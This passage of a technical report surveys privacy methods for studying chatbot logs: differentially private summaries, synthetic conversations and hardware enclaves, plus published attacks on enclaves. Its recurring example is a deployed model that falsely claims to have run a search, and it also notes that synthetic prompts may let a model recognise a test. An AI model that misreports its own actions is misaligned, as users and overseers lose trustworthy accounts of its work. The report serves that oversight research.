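| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

Noise makes the attacker less precise by producing false answers. In a planted cluster, only the target's conversation mentions the disease, so the disease has a true count of one. If Urania uses ε = 5 for keywords, as in its weakest setting, about 27% of the keywords that nobody used will also get a noisy count of at least one. A list of 200 such words would produce more than 50 false candidates. As ε grows, most of the noise values become zero and the real disease stands out.

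A random guess among the 47 diseases would be right about 2% of the time, so even at ε = 25 the output revealed a lot. The formal guarantee would have allowed it to reveal far more. At that value, e^ε is about 72 billion, so an attacker who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion could end up more than 99.99% certain without violating the guarantee. The precision figures therefore show how one attack performed, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a better attack reaching 100%. Annamalai and colleagues chose these ε values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditing model and say that real deployments typically don't use them.

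Urania's test settings aren't much more reassuring. If Dana's manager thinks there is a 10% chance that she has a certain disease, at ε = 5 that estimate could rise as high as 94%. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leak would usually be much smaller. But ε = 5 is the strictest setting in the table, and Urania already lost more than 90% of the topics at that setting.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), a Google team that overlaps with Urania's, tested Urania at lower values of ε in *Calliope*. They gave its clustering and keyword steps an ε of 0.1, 1 or 10 each. Urania's quality fell rapidly at the small values, where it couldn't produce a reasonable number of clusters or describe them well. Most of the test collections had only 13,000 to 50,000 short texts, and the same noise does less damage to larger collections.

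In the talk *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, Google engineer Pravilov (2026) covered the operational challenges of using Urania in real settings. Google's ATLAS study, published a month later, relied on redaction and minimum cluster sizes, which *CLIOPATRA* classes as heuristic protection.

### Counting a rare behaviour

The results are much better for a researcher who already knows what to count. Suppose a model invents a search in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, or 30 in a million. If each user contributes one conversation, adding or removing a user changes the count by at most one. Laplace noise at ε = 1 then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

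When a sample is expected to contain about 30 cases, chance alone makes the count vary by about 5.5 (√30), so the noise added for privacy contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty, and classifier errors matter far more.

Urania protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for a user who contributes many. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, even its strictest setting amounts to an ε of 250. To protect all of a user's conversations together at an ε of 1, the provider has to scale the noise to the largest number of conversations anyone may contribute.

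| Most conversations per user | Standard deviation of the noise | 95% of published values for a true count of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 27 to 33 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 15 to 45 |
| 50 | 71 | −120 to 180 |

With a cap of 50, the published number is almost useless for telling whether the behaviour occurs at all, although the same error would hardly affect the count of a common behaviour.

A low cap reduces the noise but discards data. Suppose the million conversations come from 200,000 users and the provider keeps one at random from each. About six cases remain, and the standard error is nearly 50% of the estimated rate, mostly because there are so few cases. If the provider used all the conversations and added no noise, the standard error would be about 18%.

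The cap can also bias the result. If people who talk to a chatbot every day are more likely to become dependent on it, keeping one conversation per person gives them less weight and makes dependence look rarer than it is. *Click Without Compromise* (2024) describes the same trade-off between bias and noise in online advertising. Its method chooses a new cap each day from a differentially private estimate of how much people contribute. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) shows how to choose a cap that comes within a factor of two of the best one when the categories are fixed in advance.

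Sometimes the researcher can avoid the problem by counting users instead of conversations. The number of users who received at least one invented search changes by at most one when a user leaves, however many conversations that user had, so the noise stays at 1.4 and the researcher doesn't have to discard any conversations. But a user whom the model misled 20 times counts the same as one it misled once.

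*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) builds summaries on counts of this kind. Its system, DP-SPIN, starts with a list of concepts fixed without looking at the private texts. It assigns each text a total weight of at most one, spread over up to three of these concepts. For user-level protection, it adds up each person's weights and scales them down if they exceed a cap. It then adds noise to each concept's total and publishes the ten largest. A language model writes a report from these figures, and a separate program checks that they support every concept and comparison the report mentions.

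In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of one review per person, the ten published concepts had nearly as much total weight as the true top ten. This would be easier for most methods with reviews than with chat logs, since many Yelp reviewers wrote only one review and so the cap removed none of their data. Fixed concepts also suit tracking a model over time, because "invented a search" can mean the same thing in every study, whereas clusters change.

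Razeghi also planted a known theme in the data to see how often it would be published. When only a few texts contained the theme, it was seldom published. One reason is that only ten themes could be published, so more common themes would keep a rare behaviour out even without noise. A safety team could instead publish the noisy count for every behaviour on a short list.

### Repeating the study

Providers want to know whether a behaviour is becoming more common, so they have to measure it repeatedly. If they protect single conversations, a year of weekly reports at ε = 1 gives each conversation a total privacy loss of only 1, because it appears in one week's data. But a regular user appears in every week's data, so that person's total privacy loss rises to 52.

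To keep each user's total privacy loss for the year at 1, the provider could limit the loss from each weekly report to 1/52. Even if users contribute only one conversation a week, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 74, more than twice a weekly count of 30. Privacy loss accumulates more slowly with the bell-shaped noise that the Census Bureau used. Using it would reduce the standard deviation to about 39, with a δ of one in a million, but that is still larger than the count. One report a year would give a far more precise number, but the provider might learn of a new problem eleven months late.

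Revising a study also uses up the privacy budget if each version is released outside the company. If staff examine the unprotected results and adjust their prompts until the published version looks right, their choices depend on private data, and the formal guarantee doesn't cover that dependence. Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both leave continuously arriving conversations to future work.

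### Finding what nobody has named

Suppose instead that the 30 invented searches were the first, so nobody had thought to count them. Urania could reveal them only if its keyword list included a suitable word. A public list might predate the behaviour and so lack one. If the list were drawn from the private conversations, a word appearing in 30 of them would have only a one in 3,000 chance of passing partition selection at ε = 1.

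Even if the keyword list included the right word, the cases would be hard to find. If Urania sorted a million conversations into 300 clusters, the average cluster would hold over 3,000. Even if all thirty cases fell into one cluster of that size, they would make up less than 1% of it, and their keyword would have to outrank the words that describe the rest. The summaries, like Clio's, might not mention the false search.

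Calliope handles small values of ε better because it avoids clustering by embeddings. A language model extracts five keywords from each conversation, partition selection removes the rare ones, and another prompt turns the rest into a set of topics. The model then assigns each conversation to a topic and repeats the process within each topic. The prompt for the internal summaries has the model keep exact product names, the opposite of Clio's approach. Privacy doesn't depend on removing identifying details from these summaries, because they never leave the system.

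In Cohen and colleagues' tests, Calliope's descriptions made it easier to tell which topic a text belonged to, and its results compared well with Urania's when people judged them side by side. Processing about a million short requests cost $175 with Calliope and $40 with Urania. None of the tests used chatbot conversations.

Calliope still finds topics through keywords that many conversations share. When the noise removes every keyword, the language model proposes topics from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues consider this a graceful failure because the topics remain coherent. But it can mislead someone looking for unexpected behaviour, because a sensible list of topics may contain no information about the conversations.

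By definition, differential privacy limits how much one conversation can affect the output, so the first few cases of a new behaviour can barely affect it either. A provider can use these methods to publish how often a model invents searches, but someone usually has to notice the first invented search by less private means. Staff could find it with the internal version of a tool like Clio, or with an automated search inside a hardware enclave, which limits what they can see.

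## Synthetic conversations

A provider could also publish synthetic conversations, which are artificial records that statistically resemble real ones. A researcher could read a synthetic conversation in full without learning a real user's private information. Statistical agencies tried creating synthetic survey records long before anyone tried creating synthetic chats.

### Artificial survey records

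In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies fit a statistical model to a confidential survey and release only artificial records drawn at random from the model. In the same year Roderick Little suggested keeping the real respondents but replacing the values that posed the greatest privacy risk. Under both proposals, the agency makes several versions of the file so that researchers can see how much their results vary across versions. Reiter recalls in *Synthetic Data* that most people thought agencies were unlikely ever to release such data.

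The US Census Bureau made a synthetic dataset, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, in 2003, based on the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which it had linked to tax and benefit records. Staff used regressions to predict each variable from the others and replaced the real values with random draws from those predictions. Researchers develop an analysis on the synthetic file and send their program to the Bureau. Staff run it on the confidential file, check the output for disclosure risks and return what they can release.

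In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty ran the same analyses on both files and compared the results. The median error was 8% for descriptive figures such as averages, and 24% for results from statistical models. Of 94 model estimates, 59 led to the same conclusion on both files. In 31 cases the synthetic file missed a relationship that was statistically significant in the real data. It produced a false relationship in two cases and reversed a real one in another two.

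When the researchers merged in outside data that the Bureau hadn't used to build the synthetic file, the synthetic results bore almost no relation to the real ones. The file also poorly reproduced changes in a person's earnings over time, because the Bureau had mostly modelled each year's earnings level. A synthetic file preserves the relationships its makers modelled, and someone who has only that file can't easily tell which ones are missing.

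The service was still running in July 2025, when the Bureau last revised its page *Synthetic SIPP Data*. There, the Bureau says that a simple check can take as little as seven working days, and strongly urges researchers not to publish results without one. The Commerce Department's 2026 ban on noise also covers synthetic data, so the file's future is uncertain.

### Training a generator with noisy gradients

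Conversations don't have a fixed set of columns as survey records do, so a provider needs a language model to generate synthetic ones. The obvious approach is to fine-tune a model on real conversations, which means training it further until it writes similar ones. Without privacy protection, the model may memorise some of the real conversations.

DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits what the model can learn from any single conversation. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program takes a random batch of conversations and computes a gradient for each, which is a list of the adjustments that would make the model predict that conversation better. Ordinary training averages these gradients and applies the result. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the sum:

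update = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where gᵢ is the gradient for conversation i, B is the batch size and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to C. If C is 1 and Dana's conversation has a gradient of length 20, the program scales it down to a twentieth. The model tends to predict unusual conversations badly, so they tend to have long gradients and lose the most.

Each training step adds to the total privacy loss, but once training ends, the provider can generate any number of conversations without further privacy loss, because generation is post-processing. The training program has to read the raw conversations and change the model's weights, so this method can't be used with models available only through another company's service.

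### Letting real conversations vote

Private Evolution generates synthetic data using only API access to a model. Lin and colleagues introduced it for images in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), and Xie and colleagues adapted it for text in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024). In the text version, a language model writes candidate texts without seeing any private data. The method then uses embeddings to find the candidate most similar to each real text, counts each match as a vote, and keeps the candidates that receive many votes.

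Suppose a provider has 1,000 real conversations about work, and a language model has written four candidate synthetic conversations. The provider counts the votes for each candidate and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count.

| Candidate: the user asks for | True votes | Noisy votes | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a job application | 520 | 531 | 53% |
| Advice on telling an employer about an illness | 410 | 402 | 40% |
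| An explanation of overtime pay | 67 | 73 | 7% |
| A poem about autumn | 3 | −6 | 0% |

The provider treats the negative count as zero and draws candidates at random according to the last column. A language model then writes variations on the ones drawn. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), the model may rephrase a text or fill in words that the program has masked at random. The variations become the candidates for the next round.

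Dana's conversation is one of the 410 votes for the second candidate. Removing it would change one count by one, so the noise hides whether she took part. Ten rounds with this much noise give a total ε of about 1.7, with a δ of one in a million. The language model receives only the winning candidates and no real conversations.

In the next round, one variation might happen to describe an engineer with a muscle disease. Dana's conversation would vote for it, but perhaps no other would, and a single vote is too small to detect with noise of 10.

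*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads the real texts but chooses each next word by a differentially private procedure. Words that a model could have predicted without the real texts use none of the privacy budget.

### Results on chat data

In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) generated synthetic requests so that annotators would not have to read those of real chatbot users. They took 180,000 user messages from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, treated them as private and discarded the chatbots' replies. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the messages with a variant of DP-SGD, then used it to generate a million new requests. They grouped these into 1,000 clusters, counted how many real messages were closest to each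 cluster, added noise to the counts and kept synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

The vote raised the total ε only from 5.94 to 5.98, but it increased MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text match, from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Yu and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the synthetic requests and trained a smaller model on the results. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model's replies beat a baseline's 67.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a model trained on the real requests.

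These are good results for training, although the guarantee covers single messages and is therefore much weaker for frequent users.

Whole conversations are harder to imitate than opening requests. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 WildChat conversations averaging about 2,800 tokens and turned the vote of Private Evolution into a training signal. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, writes conversations and earns a reward based on their similarity to the real ones, with noise added to the score. To measure usefulness, the researchers trained GPT-2, an old and small model, on the synthetic conversations and tested how often it correctly predicted the next token in real conversations it hadn't seen.

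| What GPT-2 learned from | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, using DP-SGD | 47.1% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| DP-RFT's conversations | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| Private Evolution's conversations | 43.5% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
| Conversations from the untrained Qwen model | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |

Removing the noise hardly changes the results for either synthetic method, so something other than privacy must be limiting them. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* that Private Evolution is limited because the votes show which candidates are close to real texts, but not how to change them to get closer. DP-RFT had higher next-token accuracy than Private Evolution and used less than half the computing time. However, its conversations appear less varied, and Private Evolution's were closer to WildChat by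 a standard measure of the distance between two collections.

Bao and colleagues' own method divides the embedding space of the real texts into small regions, discards those with too few texts, and publishes a noisy average embedding for each of the rest. A model then turns each average into text. The calculation can run across users' devices and two servers, so no company has to collect the texts, provided the servers don't collude.

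On LMSYS-Chat, with GPT-2 adding paraphrases, 96% of the synthetic texts at ε = 4 were close to a common real text, and 82% of the common real texts had a synthetic one close by. The figures for Private Evolution were 92% and 80%. "Close" is a loose standard here, since at ε = 8 the average distance from a synthetic text to the nearest common real one was 0.56, compared with 0.06 for real texts from the same collection and 1.29 for texts from unrelated collections.

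These measures capture little about a model's conduct. A synthetic collection could score well on all of them even if it left out every invented search in the real conversations, because a few dozen invented searches in a million conversations barely affect the average distance or the accuracy of next-token predictions.

### Attacks on synthetic text made without a guarantee

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether the noise added for differential privacy is still needed when the released text is synthetic. They fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles without differential privacy and had it write a synthetic collection of the same size. The training data also included about half of 1,000 test texts they had prepared, each repeated 12 times. They then ran a membership inference attack, in which an attacker who saw only the synthetic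 collection had to work out which test texts the model had trained on.

The attacker counts how often each word follows another in the synthetic text and uses the counts to calculate how likely the test text is. The attacker then compares this likelihood with those calculated from other synthetic collections, some from models trained on the test text and some from models that weren't. For ordinary reviews and news articles, the attack reached AUCs of 0.74 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. It detected a slight shift in the frequency of word pairs. The synthetic collections seldom repeated even four words in a row from a test text.

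This leak is real but modest. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model directly reached 0.91 and 0.99 on the same texts. The attack on synthetic text also relied on detailed knowledge of the training data and on repetition, whereas Dana's conversation would normally appear once. Someone who returned to the same problem in a dozen chats would be more exposed, because near-copies also make memorisation more likely.

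Another unproven defence is to have a language model rewrite each record. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested this on 5,000 artificial patient records. They added 100 more that each contained an invented drug name, repeating some up to 64 times. They then trained models on the records and measured how readily the models produced the invented names.

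Masking identifiers with OpenAI's Privacy Filter gave little protection, because the filter doesn't treat a drug name as an identifier. DP-SGD at ε = 8 protected the names well but made the model worse at predicting new records. The best compromise was to have a strong model, such as GPT-5.5, replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one. This resisted leakage even for records repeated 64 times, with little loss of capability. However, it carries no formal guarantee, and another kind of attack might be more successful.

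In Zhao and colleagues' example, the rewritten record replaces the invented drug with imatinib, a real cancer drug, although the patient's listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. This substitution may be harmless in training data, but in a study of medical advice it could turn a chatbot's correct answer into a dangerous one.

### What a synthetic reply can show

A more basic problem for research on behaviour is that the generator writes both sides of a synthetic conversation. Suppose Dana's provider trains a generator on its logs, and in one synthetic conversation the assistant claims to have checked the maritime rules. The generator may have learned to produce such claims from the deployed model's logs, or it may have produced them already before that training. Any tool record in the conversation is made up too. Counting such claims therefore measures how often the generator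 writes them, which may differ from how often the deployed model made them.

Researchers can avoid this by generating only the user's messages and giving them to the deployed model with its usual tools. If a synthetic user asks about an illness and a medical examination, and the model says it has checked the rules when its tool record is empty, the model really has made a false claim. Yu and colleagues' method would suit this because it protects and imitates only user messages. The deployed model's replies add no privacy loss unless it has memorised private conversations.

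This approach still measures behaviour towards imaginary users. After the first reply, another model has to play the user, and it may act more patient or less easily hurt than a person would. The approach also can't show whether someone became dependent on the chatbot over several months. Synthetic messages may also be worded oddly enough for the model to identify the conversation as a likely test. Bao and colleagues used GPT-2 to score how unpredictable their synthetic texts were, and at ε = 4 the average score was 135, compared with 30 for real LMSYS-Chat messages. Regenerating replies to real conversations avoids the odd wording but requires the provider to process the private text again.

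Synthetic conversations may be more useful if they are used as the SIPP file was. Outside researchers could write and test a classifier on them, and the provider could then run it on the real logs and return a noisy count. In Anthropic's pilot, synthetic conversations modelled on Claude's traffic might have exposed the questions that worked on WildChat but gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Researchers would still need to check their results against real data, as a third of the SIPP estimates show.

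### Why rare conversations disappear

The conversations that would most interest a safety researcher are often the least likely to be reflected in a synthetic collection. As with private summaries, the privacy guarantee limits how much the first few cases can affect the result. Suppose an invented search would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing anywhere in the synthetic collection if no real conversation contained one. At ε = 1, a single real case can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, and three cases can raise it to at most about 20 in 10,000. The guarantee stops limiting the chance at about ten cases, but the method may still miss them.

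In Private Evolution, real conversations can vote only for candidates that a language model has already written. If no candidate shows an assistant falsely claiming to have run a search, real conversations with such a claim will vote for the nearest candidate, probably an honest exchange on the same subject. Even if a suitable candidate exists, the embeddings may reflect the topic so strongly that the votes hardly distinguish a false claim from a true one.

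Some methods remove rare texts on purpose. Bao and colleagues count a text as infrequent if fewer than 100 texts in the collection are close to it, and they designed their method to avoid producing anything similar to such texts. On one collection of about a million instructions, the synthetic texts covered 39% of the common texts but only 3.9% of the whole collection. Among the common texts, those with fewer neighbours were further from the nearest synthetic text. In Yu and colleagues' study, the clusters with the fewest votes had no coherent meaning.

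Leaving out the noise doesn't solve this. Meeus and colleagues found that the stranger they made a test text, the better the fine-tuned model memorised it. Yet the strangest texts had so little effect on the synthetic collection that the attack on it did no better than guessing. The prompts asked for typical reviews and articles, and the program excluded the least likely words at each step, so the model seldom reproduced what it had memorised. This protects people with unusual stories, but the protection isn't guaranteed.

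Synthetic data that omits a kind of conversation can also make a wrong result look precise. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 asks about maritime rules, and the deployed model invents a search in half of those and in no others. A researcher gives the model 100,000 synthetic requests, none of which mentions maritime rules, and finds no invented searches. The usual calculation then gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, when the true rate is 5 in 100,000.

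## Processing conversations inside hardware enclaves

Synthetic conversations lose most rare cases, so a researcher looking for those cases needs a program that reads the real text. A hardware enclave lets a program do this on a server without letting the people who run the server read the text too. (Some institutions also call their supervised research rooms enclaves, but this section is about processors.)

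### What an enclave hides and what it proves

The enclaves in today's servers usually protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. The processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from all other software, including the software that manages the server. It also encrypts what it writes to the memory chips, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.

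The processor also issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its initial memory. Altering the code changes this fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprint and its own firmware version with a key unique to the chip. A user's device can check the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then compare the fingerprint with that of the published code.

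Attestation identifies the program an enclave is running but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the published code emailed a user's transcript to their employer, the enclave would still run it and issue a valid attestation. The enclave protects the conversations it receives, but a separate safeguard has to limit what the program releases.

Differential privacy can do that, and it also benefits from the enclave. If the hardware is secure, an enclave can hold the original data and add noise only to the final results. Users then don't have to trust the operator, and researchers avoid the much larger errors that come from adding noise to each person's data.

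### Google's Provably Private Insights

Google announced a system of this kind in October 2025. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its deployment in Recorder, an app that transcribes and summarises recordings on Google's Pixel phones. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings. The system takes some transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

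Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the technical details:

1. The phone checks that Google's key service runs inside an enclave and that its code appears in a public, tamper-resistant log. The log stops Google from secretly giving some users a different version.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it. The policy must also appear in the log.
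3. The key service gives the decryption key only to enclaves running those programs.
4. Gemma 3, an open Google model, reads each transcript separately and answers a fixed question, such as what topic it concerns. The program resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.
5. Another program adds up the answers and adds noise. Google receives only a differentially private histogram, which is a noisy count for each topic.

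The key service also records how much of the privacy budget each analysis has used. It keeps this record in the same protected memory as the keys, so if Google restarted the service to wipe the record and analyse the transcripts again, the keys would be lost too.

An attacker could use planted records to exploit even the way the system chooses its settings. If a record can count towards several categories, the system has to cap how many, and it bases the cap on the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per record. Suppose an attacker surrounds Dana's record with 99 planted ones, of which 82 fall into one category each and 17 into two. The 83rd percentile is then one if Dana's record falls into one category and two if it falls into two, so the exact percentile would reveal which. The system therefore uses a differentially private estimate for this step too.

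Google published the Recorder result as a chart of how common each topic is, using ε = 1, which Lagzdin and Ramage call a user-level guarantee. But Cheu and colleagues say that the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit, and that a team wanting to protect a user's whole week must schedule uploads carefully. Both descriptions can be right if each phone sends one upload per period. If a phone sent ten in that period, the guarantee for its owner would weaken to ε = 10.

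A chart of topics does not show how well Recorder's AI features work. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model inside the enclave could grade Recorder's summaries, which would be closer to a study of model behaviour.

### What an outsider can check

Google has published the code for the key service and the analysis programs so that anyone can rebuild the exact files that run on its servers. Its repository, *Confidential Federated Compute*, has instructions for matching the log entries and the phones' verification records to that code.

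| Claim | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Only certain programs can decrypt the transcripts | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| The output satisfies differential privacy with a stated ε and δ | Yes, on the same condition |
| The model answers a particular question | No, the access policy leaves the question open |
| The data becomes unreadable on schedule | No |
| The model's answers are correct | No |

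Cheu and colleagues left the question out of the policy because the noise protects users whatever Google asks. Even a question written to single out one person would return only noisy totals. But the policy does not help users who object to the question itself.

It is hard to prove that keys are erased on schedule because the enclave has no reliable clock of its own. The key service erases keys when they expire, but it gets the time from Google's servers. Google has a reason to keep that time accurate, since phones reject keys with the wrong dates.

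### Attacks on the hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacked enclaves by placing a probe between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. These processors' memory encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled data, so the researchers could match repeated patterns to recover a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then forge attestations for software running outside any enclave, including AI workloads that were supposed to run on protected Nvidia chips. They also extracted keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newer Zen 5 processors.

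Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what they promise. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD does the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no fix.

That answer is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers and trusts the cloud company to guard the building. It is much less reassuring for users of Google's system, because the company they want protection from owns the building. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors in data centres known to be secure, but Google's data centres would meet that condition.

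Other attacks need only control of the server's software. The program that splits text into tokens for a language model looks up each piece in a table. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that an Intel server's operator can track which parts of the table the program reads, and so work out the text without decrypting any memory. For Gemma 3, the model family Google uses for Recorder, the recovered prompts were on average 94.2% similar to the originals.

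Intel responds in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent the attack by following the company's security advice. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they consider the loss of speed acceptable. *OTRO* (2026) explores another design for the same purpose. The leak therefore seems fixable, but each developer has to fix it. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's system does not yet protect against leaks of this kind.

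Recorder runs on AMD processors, whose enclaves have leaks similar to those described in *TDXRay*, although AMD says in its notice on that paper that the research reveals no new vulnerability in its processors. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) tested three privacy applications on AMD hardware and found several leaks, including a hidden channel that could carry data out at 497 kilobits per second, fast enough to send a 3,000-word conversation in less than half a second. In its *SNPeek* notice, AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope, and points to protections in its Zen 5 processors, including the feature that Chuang and colleagues bypassed with their probe.

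Two further attacks on AMD enclaves can forge attestations without physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, an attack called Fabricked also lets a malicious operator read and change the protected memory, and it works every time. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's signing keys from a secret seed so that old, flawed firmware can't produce newer versions' keys. Shen and Qin used a flaw disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then recovered the seed. Anyone with the seed can sign a report that falsely shows the chip has the latest firmware.

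AMD told Shen and Qin that its expert saw no need for action, since the attack depends on the flaw AMD had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code that AMD can't replace on existing chips. If users' devices accept attestations from Milan processors, an operator needs only one such processor to impersonate an up-to-date enclave.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that forging an attestation takes cutting-edge expertise. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could build the equipment used in their attack, so expertise may be a weaker barrier than it was. Even so, an enclave makes casual misuse much harder. An employee who could otherwise open a chat with a password would have to attach a probe to a production server or run attack software on it.

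### Trust in the chip maker

Cheu and colleagues assume that the company running the analysis and the company making the chips are independent and do not collude. That is plausible while Google uses AMD's processors, but Google also hopes to run larger models on TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Google says the trusted TPU servers in its Private AI Compute service run only attested code and resist physical extraction of data. If Provably Private Insights moved to those servers, Google would both run the analysis and design the chips meant to protect users' data from it.

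Google researchers expect people to keep finding new weaknesses in enclaves. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a second layer of protection for SafetyCore, an Android service that detects unwanted content. Each phone encrypts its figures so that the server can add them up without decrypting any phone's contribution. Someone who broke into the enclave would see only the combined, noisy result. The drawback is that each phone has to compute its own figures first. The server can add encrypted numbers this way, but it can't run a language model on an encrypted transcript.

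### Errors that nobody can see

Publishing code lets outsiders look for mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will find them all. For example, according to a Google review of Intel's TDX enclave software, earlier reviews by Google, Microsoft and Intel had each found several vulnerabilities.

The language model can also misread a transcript. As with any classifier, when a behaviour is rare, false flags can far outnumber real cases. Researchers would normally check a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, but an enclave that works as intended prevents them from reading any.

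Gemma 3 is free to download, so anyone who knows the question can test the model outside the enclave on scripted or donated conversations. As with classifiers validated on WildChat, the error rate may be different on private text.

Trying a badly worded question again with better wording also requires new data, because the sample access policy in Cheu and colleagues' paper allows the system to use each upload only once.

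An enclave could in principle run an open-ended search for new misbehaviour, but the researcher would learn only what the rule for releasing results allowed. In the talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Google engineer Rakshita Tandon illustrated the Recorder rule with three topics. The system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for an "alien encounter", which a researcher looking for strange behaviour would want most. A looser rule, such as releasing short descriptions of the oddest cases, would reveal more misbehaviour but give users less privacy. The provider could use the enclave to prove to users which rule it had chosen.

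### Cost and scale

As of June 2026, Google's production system ran only on ordinary processors, according to Tandon. It used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and handled up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. At that batch size, the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's 2026 study would take about 13 batches. Speed and memory become serious problems for models with more than 20 billion parameters.

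A small model may be good enough to separate reminders from business meetings. Deciding whether a chatbot misled someone is much harder, and OpenAI's tests of AI judges suggest that stronger models do it better. Google plans to use Nvidia's protected graphics chips as well as its TPUs, which would allow larger models and methods such as Urania's private clustering. This would also add Intel's TDX, which Hornetz and colleagues attacked.

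### When the provider already has the chats

Google designed its system for data on people's phones, and it never holds a readable copy of the transcripts it analyses. The enclave and the access policy therefore control everything Google can learn from them. A chatbot provider usually has a readable copy already. If Dana's provider sent her conversation through an enclave, its staff could still open the original in the database, and a court could still demand it.

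An enclave would let analysts and contractors study the logs without access to the text, and it would let the provider prove which program had produced a published figure. The provider could not prove that it had given the program all the conversations. If it wanted to look good, it could leave out the worst ones, and the attestation would still be valid. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log before anyone chose a question would make later omissions detectable.

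To match what Google promises Recorder users, a chat provider would have to stop keeping readable logs. Users' devices would encrypt each message, the chatbot would run inside an enclave, and a key service would control which programs could read the stored conversations. Hornetz and colleagues note that Meta already processes some WhatsApp data with AI in enclaves, and that Anthropic has developed software for running models in them. But a provider that encrypted its logs this way could no longer open a chat to investigate abuse or fix a fault unless it approved a program for that purpose. That program would have to appear in the public log, where users could see the exception.

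### Evaluations inside enclaves

AI companies and evaluators have also begun to use enclaves to protect tests. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations, in which an outside evaluator's questions are run on a company's model inside a protected graphics chip. This keeps the questions secret, so the company can't train its model on them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes such a test, run with the nonprofit's software. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot that involved staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute but used an open model in place of Anthropic's.

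These projects protect test questions and models, not users' conversations. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that involve real-world or sensitive data. The enclave setup used in these projects could be adapted to chat logs, with the evaluator supplying a classifier and the provider supplying the conversations. If the evaluator kept the classifier secret, however, the provider couldn't check whether it was designed to copy out someone's chat. To prevent that, a separate program that both sides had inspected would have to reduce the classifier's answers to noisy totals before anything left the enclave.

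## Controlled access for outside researchers

A hardware enclave can restrict what a program releases, but someone still has to decide who may run a program and which queries it may make. Statistical agencies have made these decisions for decades. They publish coarse tables for everyone and let approved researchers work with the detailed records under supervision, which is called controlled access.

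### The Five Safes

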